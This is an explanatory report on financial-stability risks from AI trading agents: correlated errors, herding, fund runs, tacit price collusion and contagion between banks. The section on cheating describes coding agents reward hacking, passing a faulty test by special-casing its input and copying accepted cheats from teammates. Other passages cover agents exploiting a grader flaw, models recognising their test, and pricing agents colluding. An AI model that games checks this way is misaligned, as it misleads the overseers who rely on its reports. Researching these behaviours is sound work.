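Contamination is a problem in historical tests too. A model trading in a simulation of March 2020 has probably read that shares crashed and later recovered. Wang and Saxena found clear signs of such memory when they replayed a false report from 2013 about an attack on the White House. Gemini 3.5 Flash sold in 28% of its decisions and, in most of the others, identified the report as a hoax. When the researchers replaced "Barack Obama" with "the President", it sold in 96% of its decisions. Testers can disguise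 names, dates and price levels, invent new events, or use events from after the model's training.

A model may also recognise the experiment it is being tested on. When Saxena and colleagues showed the models only the instructions, o3, GPT-5 Mini, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash could name the original experiment, and Gemini sometimes used the market's price formula without having been given it. None of the models could give the height of the human bubbles, and most did not reproduce them, so memory probably doesn't explain the main results. But an agent that treats a market as a puzzle with a known answer, or as a game with no real money at stake, may take risks that it would avoid in real use. Testers can search its written reasoning for references to an experiment and check whether its trades change when the same market is described differently.

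### Uses that don't require a forecast

Many simulations will fail some of these checks and still be useful for finding mechanisms. Wang and Saxena's market shows how a crash can arise when agents sell whole positions faster than other traders can buy them, although a bank couldn't use it to estimate how often a real share will crash. Crashes became much rarer when the agents decided at different times, so timing is part of the explanation.

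Simulation can also rank designs when it can't predict their exact results. Wang and Saxena tried 15 versions of the market with 400 DeepSeek agents, and the largest shock caused falls of between 8.6% and 35.9%, a range far too wide for a forecast. Yet in every version, an automatic freeze on orders combined with fixed loss limits kept the fall within 1.1 percentage points of the baseline. A bank can have some confidence in a ranking that holds when the assumptions change, though all 15 versions share one basic market design.

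A bank can use the results to decide what to check in live use. It could measure how long its agents take to decide, how often they sell a whole position in one order, and how many of their trades follow the same news item within a few minutes. It could also trigger the freeze during a quiet period to see whether it stops the agents' orders before they reach the exchange.

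## How can individually accurate AI traders make a market less stable?

A trader can judge most prices correctly and still make a market less stable, because prices respond to everyone's orders together. Many traders' independent mistakes largely cancel out, but shared mistakes add up. Ross and colleagues turned this idea into a formula and tested it with language models.

### Why shared behaviour doesn't average out

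They split each trade into two parts:

trade = λ × (true value − price) + remainder

The first part corrects mispricing, and the remainder is the rest of the order. λ is the number of shares the trader usually trades per dollar of mispricing. Suppose a share is worth $120 but trades at $100, and λ is 0.2. The corrective part of the order is 4 shares. If the trader buys 7, perhaps because the price has been rising, the remainder is 3. A remainder isn't always a mistake, since following a trend or running short of cash can also produce one.

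Let s be the variance of one model's remainder and r the average correlation between the remainders of two models. With N models, the variance of the summed remainders consists of N variances of s and N(N − 1) covariances of rs. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average remainder:

variance = (Ns + N(N − 1)rs)/N² = (1 − r)s/N + rs

Only the first term shrinks as N grows, so rs is a floor. Ross and colleagues measured s as 0.021 and the floor as 0.010, so r is about 0.48.

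| Number of models | Variance if r = 0.48 | Variance if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.0002 |

Even an unlimited number of these models would be equivalent to only 1/r, or about 2.1, independent ones. Tests of one model at a time can't measure r. If a new model lowered s to 0.018 and raised r to 0.70, each trader would behave more predictably, but the floor would rise to about 0.013.

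How far the price strays also depends on the corrective part. If the traders together close a share c of the mispricing in each round, and the remainders are independent from round to round, then

variance of the mispricing = variance of the average remainder/(1 − (1 − c)²)

At the floor of 0.010, this is 0.013 if traders close half of the gap each round and 0.053 if they close a tenth. Traders can also overcorrect. If a share is $10 too cheap and their combined buying raises its price by $25, it becomes $15 too expensive. The same response would then cause a larger swing the other way, even though every trader had measured the mispricing correctly.

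### Three experiments

To measure the correlation, Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 market scenarios that varied the mispricing, recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. Each model answered each scenario five times, and they averaged those answers. They then removed the part of each average that mispricing explained and compared what remained for all 21 pairs of models.

Pairs of models with higher general capability had more strongly correlated remainders, whether the researchers measured capability by MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, or by ratings based on users' votes. Pairs from the same company were not significantly more alike than other pairs.

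The second experiment put one family of models at a time into a market with traders who bought and sold at random. Over 100 rounds, the asset's true value rose from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The AI traders saw an imprecise estimate of this value. As AI traders replaced random ones, the tracking error (the average distance between price and true value) fell steadily.

| Market with only AI traders | Response to mispricing (λ) | Tracking error |
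|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | 1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | 2.10 |

Sonnet had the highest capability scores of the three models but also the largest error, apparently because it traded the most cautiously. Three models are too few to establish a general rule.

In the third experiment, every trader also read eight pieces of commentary in each round. In one version, the commentary was generic and pointed in no consistent direction, and all orders moved the price towards the true value. In the other version, all eight pieces claimed that the estimate of the asset's value was 25% to 30% too high. In this version, tracking error rose with the share of AI traders and reached five to seven times the baseline when all traders were AI. Only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's moved the price towards the true value.

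### Which conclusions survive?

The formula holds for any group of traders whose remainders have equal variance. Ross and colleagues checked it by drawing groups of two to eight from their own models, and the results fitted closely. This is weak evidence about other models, because the check reused the data behind the estimate. They also did not vary the number of traders in the simulated market, so they did not test whether a larger crowd leaves the same floor there.

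The link with capability is plausible but less certain than its p-values of 0.001 or lower suggest. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, and each model appears in six pairs, so one unusual model can affect more than a quarter of the data. The two capability measures also rank some models differently. For example, GPT-5.4 nano has the second-lowest MMLU-Pro score in the paper's list but the third-highest user rating.

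The correlation is also hard to interpret. The remainders include responses to trends and analysts' views, and capable models may follow these more consistently. Averaging five answers removes randomness that a single live trade would contain, which makes r higher than it would be for individual trades but leaves the floor rs unchanged.

A higher r doesn't necessarily raise the floor, because better models may also have a smaller s. If r rose from 0.48 to 0.70 but s fell from 0.021 to 0.012, the floor would drop from 0.010 to about 0.008. Ross and colleagues report one floor for the whole group of models, so they have not shown that it rises with capability. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* therefore describes a possibility.

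The finding about providers is the weakest. The paper's appendix lists eight models, two from each of four companies. If the seven models in the experiment came from this list, only three of the 21 pairs shared a provider. Three pairs are too few to rule out a sizeable effect from sharing a provider, so the study gives little support to its warning that using more providers wouldn't address the main cause of correlation.

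Even with so few runs per condition, a five- to sevenfold increase in error is probably not due to chance. Its cause is less certain. The researchers gave agents false commentary with instructions to trade on a lower estimate, and a single trader who obeyed would have valued an asset worth 100 at only about 77 to 80. Every agent also received the same commentary, so much of the correlation came from the experiment's design. Since each market contained only one family of models, the experiment can't show whether a mixture would have done better.

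It does support a narrower conclusion, that the same AI traders can improve prices when their shared information is good and distort them when it is bad. Other work supports the first part. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), an earlier version of Henning and colleagues' laboratory-market study, found that prices usually stayed close to the true value, including in markets that mixed different models. The agents' final portfolios were also more alike than people's. The evidence that bad shared information leads AI traders to distort prices still comes mostly from simulations, which the survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) recommends treating as a way to generate hypotheses.

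### Shared errors outside markets

Much larger datasets confirm that language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choices. The 60% figure mentioned earlier comes from a second leaderboard of 71 models, where random choices would have matched 33% of the time.

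More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after the researchers allowed for shared companies and designs. Sharing a company also added 6.6 percentage points of agreement on the first leaderboard and 2.2 on the second. With 349 models, this is better evidence about the effect of sharing a company than Ross's few pairs. Some of the agreement may come from mistakes in the answer keys, which would cause good models to be marked wrong on the same questions.

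AI models' forecasting errors are also highly correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical of people. The human range comes from other research, so different questions may explain part of the gap. An unexpected event also makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, which raises the correlation even if they reason independently.

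Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured the effect on a group. They had copies of Llama 3.1 8B bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The errors of two copies had a correlation of 0.70, so ten copies were worth

10/(1 + 9 × 0.70) ≈ 1.4 independent forecasters

Going from five copies to 40 hardly changed this number. The ten-agent market chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent's 70.2%.

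Begin and colleagues also found a likely cause: preference optimisation, which trains a model towards answers that people or other models prefer. The correlation rose from 0.56 before this training to 0.80 after it in a small model, and from 0.47 to 0.75 in one almost nine times as large. Preference optimisation could therefore explain some of the link between capability and correlation in Ross's study. However, the questions were about common misconceptions, which may have produced more shared errors than other subjects would.

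### The argument about algorithmic monoculture

Economists and computer scientists studied this problem before trading agents existed, under the name algorithmic monoculture, which means that many decision-makers use the same algorithm. The obvious danger is a shock that hits them all at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can lower the average quality of decisions even without a shock, and even if it is more accurate than the alternatives.

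In their model, two firms each hire one candidate, one after the other in random order. Suppose one of three candidates is outstanding. A shared algorithm ranks her first 80% of the time, and each firm's own algorithm does so 60% of the time. Otherwise, the algorithm ranks her last. The firms' own algorithms make errors independently of each other. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring her.

| | Rival uses the shared algorithm (%) | Rival uses its own (%) |
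|---|---|---|
| Firm uses the shared algorithm | 40 | 56 |
| Firm uses its own | 36 | 42 |

A firm is better off with the shared algorithm whatever its rival does. But the chance that either firm hires the candidate is 80% if both use the shared algorithm and 84% if each uses its own, because the second firm may then recognise a candidate the first has missed. Banks face a similar conflict if each chooses the most capable trading model and none bears the full cost of the correlation.

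Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that monoculture is less harmful than many people assume. If the number of jobs is fixed, one algorithm leaves the same number of people unemployed as many algorithms would, though perhaps different people. They accept that a variety of algorithms brings more information to a decision, but point out that a single algorithm could combine them all. It is unclear whether this is practical. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds that in one kind of hiring market, the loss of welfare has an upper limit and does not seem to be a grave risk.

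These replies carry over only partly to trading. A job that one candidate loses goes to another, but when every trader tries to sell at once, the price falls for all of them. A combined algorithm would help with the remainders. If everyone followed the average of ten independent models, the variance would be s/10, the same as for ten traders using one model each. But these traders would all hold the same positions and reach their loss limits together.

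### Variety in data, instructions and goals

Another reply is that traders can use the same model and still act differently, because they have different information, instructions and goals. Ross's own appendix leaves room for this. It divides the shared part of the remainder into one component common to a family of models, with variance a, and another common to everyone, with variance b. If a very large market contains M equally common families, the floor is

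floor = b + a/M

Suppose a is 0.006 and b is 0.004. The floor is then 0.010 with one model family and about 0.005 with five, but adding model families alone can never bring it below 0.004. To lower b, the traders must differ in what they read, hold or aim for. The identical starting portfolios in Ross's simulation increased b.

Wang and Saxena give an example of a large b. All three models they tested sold their whole position after one false headline, and a mixture of the three still crashed the simulated market in every run with 400 agents. Using another provider's model would have offered little protection, but giving some agents a different news source might have prevented the crash.

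Begin and colleagues compared the two kinds of variety more directly. Giving ten copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy. Mixing models lowered it to 0.40, so varying the instructions worked nearly as well on these questions.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found a similar pattern in open-ended writing, where different models often give similar answers, and recommended changes to their training. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) argued in response that rewording the prompts alone reliably makes the output more varied, but it did not settle whether quality suffers.

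In the live cryptocurrency trial where nearly half of the active agents bought one token within an hour, all the agents used the same model but had different owners. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that 92.9% of the trial's trades took place in five-minute periods with both buyers and sellers, so sharing a model did not usually make all the agents trade in the same direction. However, their portfolios became more alike during the trial, and on 3,878 occasions at least ten agents sold within a ten-minute period.

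Barton and colleagues studied a second group of agents, most of which traded with play money. The owners' settings strongly influenced how much risk these agents took, but a shared display made their choices more alike. The display showed short lists of assets, including the three with the largest recent gains. The agents chose the third-ranked gainer 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which the list left out. Even agents built on different models could crowd into the same assets if they all used this display.

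Counting the models in a market can also be misleading, because some of them may not be trading. *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (Li and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) simulated markets with five agents from each of three small model families. Mistral's agents placed 17.5% of the orders when an announcement of layoffs gave only the facts, and 57.4% when it also explained the consequences and described other traders' reactions. Across 30 matched runs, the balance of orders went from 54 net sales to 55 net purchases.

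A larger follow-up with six new events confirmed that wording changes which model families trade, though which families gained depended on the event and the text. Variety in models still mattered. After a company announced that it would issue new shares, all-Mistral markets had only buy orders and all-Qwen markets had only sell orders, while most mixed markets had both. The study did not measure the effect on prices, because large standing orders kept prices almost still.

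This evidence doesn't yet show that variety in data, instructions and goals generally matters more than variety in models. A direct test would vary each separately with the same traders and measure r for their complete systems, including their news sources and settings. No bank could do this alone, since it sees only its own agents' decisions. Industry members similarly note in the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) that correlated errors may become apparent only when firms are compared.

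## How do groups of AI agents behave in experiments on cheating, herding, runs and collusion?

Agents can make the same errors without seeing each other's decisions. Deployed agents often also read one another's work, watch the same trades and react to each other's prices, so a group may behave in ways that none of its members would alone. Researchers have studied this effect in rule-breaking, following the crowd, rushing to withdraw money and keeping prices high.

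### Cheating that spreads

An agent that writes software usually has to pass automatic tests before a system accepts its work. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the tests. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to test whether agents learn reward hacking from one another, and recorded the predictions and analysis plan for each experiment in advance.

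Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. Agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. Agents that cheated passed the faulty test, for example by writing code that checked for the test's input and returned the wrong answer.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in 7% of cases when it worked alone. Vaid then put copies of the model in teams of 4 and 16 that shared a record of each agent's code, labeled to show whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

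If a single agent has a 7% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one of 16 independent agents cheats is 69% (1 − 0.93¹⁶). If the other 15 then see that cheat marked as accepted, about 14 of them will copy it. A bank relying on the single-agent result would expect only about one cheat in the team (16 × 0.07).

In the first round, when the record was still empty and agents had seen no examples of cheating, 33% cheated. The cause was one sentence in the team's instructions, the statement that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Agents working alone with this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team members with an empty record and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68. Testing a single agent could have caught this part of the problem, but only with the team's exact instructions.

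The effect of an accepted cheat differed between models.

| Share of agents that cheated (%) | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 86 | 94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17 | 58 | 68 |

Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never copied the cheat. It was the only Anthropic model in the study. Vaid cites other research in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

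Cheating spread even when it was caught. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one in the record cheated too. One likely reason is that the record contained a cheating method that worked, while all the honest code failed. Whether a cheat was marked as accepted or rejected still had some effect, since adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered cheating from 96% to 68%.

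Warnings from honest agents worked best before the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the record showed it as accepted. Handing the work to a new agent also reduced cheating. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in 70% of cases, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39% if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not.

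Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, unlabelled, and one agent in each network cheated in every round by design. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. On the second problem, which a third of the agents received, nobody cheated. Cheating therefore doesn't always spread from a single agent, and part of the gap between 44% and 2% may come from differences between the problems.

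About 80% of the agents in the study were Luna, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so a trading agent might not copy another agent's way around a position limit as readily. But the technology site tbreak describes a similar case in mathematics. A group of agents had honestly solved 37 problems when one found a flaw in the automatic grader. The trick spread through their shared library, and within 27 minutes the group had cleared the remaining 34 problems. About 24% of the agents audited the fake proofs, warned others or filed complaints, but they had no tools to stop the cheating.

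### Following the crowd

Herding usually means that many market participants trade in the same direction at the same time. Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, use a narrower definition, in which traders disregard their own information to follow the market. They used language models to repeat a 2009 experiment whose participants were 32 finance professionals.

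In the game, an asset starts at a price of 50 and may turn out to be worth 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private hint that is right 70% of the time, sees the earlier trades, and then buys, sells or does nothing. A market maker adjusts the price after each trade.

In the first version, everyone knows the asset's value has changed. The price then reflects everything the earlier trades reveal, and traders do best by following their own hints. In the second version, there is only a 15% chance that the value has changed. Traders who receive a hint know that it has, but the market maker doesn't, so the price moves too slowly and following the crowd can be profitable. The table shows results Hansen and Lee presented in June 2026.

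| Share of decisions (%) | People, first version | AI, first version | People, second version | AI, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the private hint | 45.7 | 61.0 | 50.9 | 97.4 |
| Followed the crowd whatever the hint | 4.9 | 0 | 6.2 | 0 |
| Went against the crowd whatever the hint | 8.9 | 9.4 | 2.4 | 0 |

The AI figures are averages over four models, which differed widely in the first version. Llama 3 followed its hint in 97.7% of decisions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 37.1%.

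The models herded less than people partly because they overlooked useful information. In one round of the second version, earlier traders had bought four times and sold once, and the price was 62. Each purchase by an informed trader multiplies the odds that the asset is worth 100 by 0.7/0.3, and each sale or bad hint divides them by the same amount. A trader with a bad hint should therefore have arrived at odds of

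(0.7/0.3)⁴⁻¹⁻¹ ≈ 5.4 to 1

which makes the asset worth about 84. The exact figure is 83, because a few of the earlier traders may have had no information. Buying at 62 was right whatever the hint said. Claude 3.7 Sonnet left the earlier trades out of its calculation, valued the asset at 30 after a bad hint and chose to sell.

In the 2025 paper, Hansen and Lee described models as still reluctant to herd when given guidance on making the best decision. But in the 2026 results, models with such guidance followed the crowd in 47.4% of decisions, always when it was profitable, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15.0. A bank would probably give its trading agent similar guidance, so the zeros in the table are a poor guide to its behavior.

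The models also made less sensible decisions when colours had unfamiliar meanings. When a green hint meant good news and a red one bad news, they followed the hint in 98.5% of decisions. When Hansen and Lee swapped the colours, the models followed it in 50.8% of decisions and did the opposite of what both hints called for in 25.0%.

All four models are now old. The experiment also gave each trader an independent hint, so an agent that never herds in it could still add to a crash. AI traders that get their information from the same news feed can all sell at once without ignoring any of it, as they did after the false headline in Wang and Saxena's simulation.

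### Trading agents that can talk to each other

Agents that exchange messages have more ways to influence one another. In *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*, Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 agents practice accounts of $100,000 each and let them trade at live US prices for seven days in October. The agents ran on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Grok 4.6 or DeepSeek V4 Pro, with five groups of ten agents per model. For each model, one group worked in isolation, three had message boards, and one let its members read each other's notes. The agents had no instructions to agree with or copy one another.

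The researchers measured the share of money that pairs of agents held in the same investments, excluding a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The average overlap was 14% in DeepSeek's isolated group and 30% to 40% in its communicating groups. For Grok, it was 8% in isolation and 20% to 44% in the groups with message boards. In Grok's fourth communicating group, several agents wrote that they would avoid stocks their peers already held, and the overlap was 11%.

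All 50 Opus agents bought shares in the chipmaker TSMC, whether or not they could communicate, and five of the isolated ones bought at the same price in the same second. Without the isolated groups for comparison, agreement like this would have looked like strong evidence of copying.

Selling showed the clearest difference. The table gives the share of sales made within 30 minutes of a groupmate's sale of the same stock.

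| Model | Isolated group (%) | Communicating groups (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14 | 53–91 |
| Grok 4.6 | 31 | 40–75 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53 | 62–71 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 34 | 60–83 |

To separate the agents' influence on each other from the effect of shared news, Fayaz and colleagues used the agents' starting order each morning. An agent that started late could see a groupmate's new post, while two agents that started together could not see each other's. Seeing a post made an agent 6.8 percentage points more likely to reuse a phrase of eight or more words from it. The effect on that morning's trades was 2.4 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −4.1 to 9.3, so it could easily be zero.

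Trading rules spread more slowly, over one to four trading days. In one Opus group, all ten agents moved their automatic sell orders for TSMC to between $438 and $442. In a real market, a fall to that level would have triggered all ten sales almost at once. Each order was a sensible precaution on its own, so a test of one agent would have recorded it as good risk management.

False information spread too. A DeepSeek agent misread a news report looking back at a March attack as news of a new one, and recorded the new attack in its notes. Another agent repeated the claim within two and a half minutes. A third checked it and published a correction five minutes later, but three days later the first agent's notes still described a new attack.

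Each combination of model and channel had only one group, so the difference between any two groups may be due to chance. The result for sales is less likely to be due to chance, because all 16 communicating groups sold in step more often than the isolated group with the same model. But the practice trades did not move prices, so the experiment can't show how much damage such selling would do.

### Runs on a fund

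Investors can also affect each other without exchanging messages. A mutual fund pools their money and immediately pays out anyone who withdraws early. To raise the cash, the fund may have to sell assets at a discount, and the investors who stay bear the loss. An investor who expects others to withdraw therefore has a reason to withdraw first.

*Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, reports the main experiment on this. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Does artificial intelligence pose a threat to financial stability?* (2025) is an interview with Kazinnik about the same study, and *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) summarises it for the central bank's readers. The three publications therefore count as one piece of evidence.

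The simulated fund has 50 investors, 30 of whom can leave early and receive 1 each. An investor who stays receives

payoff = 2θ × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W)

where W is the number of others who leave and θ is the strength of the fund's investments, from 0.4 to 1. The 1.25 means that the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25 to pay out 1. With θ at 0.6, the payoffs are as follows.

| Others who leave | Payoff from staying | Payoff from leaving |
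|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.13 | 1 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 29 | 0.79 | 1 |

When θ is below 0.5, leaving is always an investor's best choice, and when θ is above about 0.77, staying is. Between those values, an investor gains nothing by leaving if everyone else stays, but does better by leaving if everyone else leaves. The same fund can therefore suffer a run or avoid one, depending on what its investors expect of each other.

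Anand and colleagues filled the 30 places with either Q-learning agents or copies of the language model DeepSeek-R1. The Q-learning agents started with no knowledge of the game and learned by trial and error over 500,000 rounds, keeping a running estimate of each action's payoff. The DeepSeek-R1 agents read a description of the game and reasoned about what to do.

| Situation | Q-learning agents | Language models |
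|---|---|---|
| One investor alone | Leaves below about 0.5 | Leaves below about 0.5 |
| 30 investors, no risk of default | All leave below about 0.56, all stay above it | Some leave and some stay between 0.5 and 0.77 |
| 30 investors, fund may default | Excessive withdrawals up to about 0.85 | Almost unchanged |
| 30 investors, each with a rough private estimate of θ | More withdrawals than theory predicts | Close to theory |

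In the version with default risk, those who stay receive nothing if the fund defaults and a larger amount if it doesn't, so that the average payoff is unchanged. The Q-learning agents' extra withdrawals come from the way they update their estimates:

new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × latest payoff

Suppose θ is 0.8 and nobody else leaves. Staying then pays 1.6 on average, but nothing in a fifth of rounds. Five defaults in a row lower the agent's estimate from an accurate 1.6 to 1.6 × 0.9⁵, or 0.94, which is less than the 1 it gets from leaving. The chance of default in all of any given five rounds is one in 3,125, but such a streak is likely over a long training period. The agent then leaves, stops collecting evidence about staying and rarely discovers its mistake. Anand and colleagues call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which is burned by a hot stove once and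 then avoids cold ones too.

The language models varied for a different reason. Their identical instructions did not say what to expect of the other investors, so some copies reasoned that everyone would see the advantage of staying, while others prepared for the rest to leave. When each copy received its own rough estimate of θ, all 30 reasoned that the others would leave if their estimates fell below some cutoff, and the group became much more predictable.

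A test with one investor and no default risk would have shown no difference between the two designs. But the hot stove effect doesn't depend on other investors, so a single-investor test with defaults would probably have revealed part of the problem. The disagreement among language models can appear only in a group.

The results also depend on the set-up. Slower learning delayed the Q-learning agents' withdrawals, and withdrawals stopped at a θ about 0.2 lower when investors could recover 0.75 after a default. The language-model agents withdrew less often when the instructions described an abstract game instead of a fund. Anand and colleagues tested only one language model and never mixed the two kinds of agent, although a real market would. Kazinnik told the Stanford Digital Economy Lab that language models are more stable but less predictable. For a supervisor, that means fewer needless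 runs but more difficulty forecasting how much money will leave a fund.

### High prices without an agreement

Tacit collusion means that sellers keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing to do so. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a day at a high price and 6 at the competitive price. A seller who undercuts the other earns 14 for one day, after which both charge the competitive price for good. If a seller values tomorrow's profit at a share δ of today's, keeping the high price is worthwhile when

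10/(1 − δ) ≥ 14 + 6δ/(1 − δ), so δ ≥ 0.5

A patient seller keeps the price high, and one that cares only about today undercuts.

Q-learning programs can learn such behaviour from experience. If a rival responds to price cuts with cuts of its own, the program lowers its estimate of what a cut will earn. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites experiments in which programs that learned independently reached high prices without communicating, though the result depended on their timing and on what they could observe. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes a common objection that these programs often need long training and that competitors may be able to exploit them.

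Language models don't need this training. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents based on DeepSeek-R1 set prices repeatedly. The agents saw their own sales and profits but did not know how demand depended on price. The researchers made some agents patient by instructing them to seek high profits over a long period.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level (%) |
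|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0 |
| Two patient agents | 22 |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10 |
| Two agents, one with less data on past prices | 7 |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8 |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21 |
| Three patient agents | 36 |
| Four patient agents | 11 |
| Five patient agents | 3 |

Differences in patience or data weakened collusion, but a difference in model size hardly did, because the smaller model followed the larger one's prices. Keppo and colleagues conclude that pairing a language model with a Q-learning program prevents sustained collusion. However, the average price with that pairing was still 8% above the competitive level, about as high as with unequal data, which only weakened collusion. Adding sellers did not always reduce the markup, which was higher with three agents than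 with two.

Testing a single agent would have raised no concern. In preliminary checks, the agents came within 5% of the right price both as monopolists and in a single round of competition. The high prices appeared only when patient agents competed repeatedly.

These results depend partly on the prompts used. Keppo and colleagues cite an earlier study in which changes in wording affected how high prices rose but did not eliminate the markup. In their own experiment, the markup was 22% with an instruction to be patient and zero without it. They also found that GPT-5-mini responded to explicit instructions to avoid collusion. A firm might ask for good long-term profits without realising that this makes high prices more likely.

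Traders in financial markets can collude by trading too little on good information. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises simulations in which learning programs did this and earned higher profits, while prices became less informative and trading became harder for others. Some programs held back because aggressive trading would bring retaliation. Others had learned the same bias, which kept profits high even in efficient markets where threats of retaliation didn't work. In simulated auctions, language models acting as sellers colluded more when they could communicate directly, and instructions about oversight and urgency also changed their behaviour.

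### The same model in different groups

A model's behaviour in one of these experiments is a poor guide to its behaviour in another. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a teammate's cheating, but all 50 Opus agents in the trading experiment bought the same stock. Agents based on DeepSeek-R1 failed to coordinate in the fund game, which they played once without seeing each other's choices. However, they settled on high prices together when they could watch a rival over many rounds.

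There is also no general rule about how much information agents should see. A shared record helped cheating spread, and Keppo and colleagues found that giving one seller less data lowered prices. But private estimates made the language models in the fund game more predictable, and warnings in a shared chat reduced cheating. A bank would therefore have to test its agents with the records, messages and market data they will have when deployed, and compare them with a matching group that cannot communicate to see what effect communication has.

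## How can one AI failure be traced through the financial system?

A costly mistake by one bank's AI agent may harm only that bank, or it may cause losses at banks that never used the agent. The spread of losses from one institution to others through debts, shared holdings or shared suppliers is called contagion. Late payments can also spread trouble, because a bank waiting for money may be unable to pay others.

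### Debts between banks

Suppose bank A fails while it owes £10 billion to bank B, and B owes £8 billion to bank C. B has capital of £11 billion and C has £9 billion. Assume that creditors recover nothing from a failed bank. B loses £10 billion and survives with capital of £1 billion, so C loses nothing.

Now suppose all three banks value their loans with the same AI model, and an error in the model costs each of them 2. B's losses rise to 12, which is more than its capital, so it fails. C then loses 8 on its loan to B and 2 from the error, and it fails too.

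| Scenario | B's capital afterwards | C's capital afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A fails | 1 | 9 |
| Model error only | 9 | 7 |
| A fails and the model errs | −1 (fails) | −1 (fails) |
| Same, but B recovers 20% of its claim on A | 1 | 7 |
| Same, but B recovers nothing and C recovers 7 of its 8 | −1 (fails) | 6 |

Separate tests of A's failure and of the model error would have found both B and C safe.

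The result depends heavily on how much creditors recover. B survives both shocks if it gets back more than 10% of what A owed. Even if B fails, its losses exceed its capital by only 1, so its remaining assets should cover all but 1 of its debts. If C is B's only creditor, C gets back 7 and survives. Assuming zero recovery therefore turns B's shortfall of 1 into a loss of 8 for C. Zero recovery is more realistic for the first days after a failure, when the bank stops paying, than for the final settlement. Legal costs and hurried sales still reduce what creditors eventually receive.

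### Forced sales

Forced sales, which cause the second round of losses in Hałaj's account, also connect banks that have never lent to each other. Gupta (2026), in *Contingent Exposure Routing for Financial AI*, describes their effect on prices with a formula that, for a single asset, becomes

total price fall = first price fall/(1 − feedback)

When a bond's price falls, the fall can cause new sales that lower the price further. Feedback is the further percentage fall caused by each 1% fall. The total fall equals the first fall divided by (1 − feedback), so if the first sales lower the price by 4% and feedback is 0.4, the total fall is 6.7%. With feedback of 0.75 the total is 16%, and with feedback of 1 or above the formula gives no stable price.

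Suppose B and C each hold 20 of this bond when A fails, and there is no model error. The first fall of 4% costs each bank 0.8, and B just survives, with 0.2 left. The full fall of 6.7% costs each bank 1.3, so B fails and, with zero recovery, C then fails too.

The formula assumes that the effect of a fall is proportional to its size. Gupta notes that insolvency, thresholds and the withdrawal of buyers require a different model. Loss limits are thresholds, so the formula may underestimate the damage when many agents sell at the same price.

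### A shared supplier

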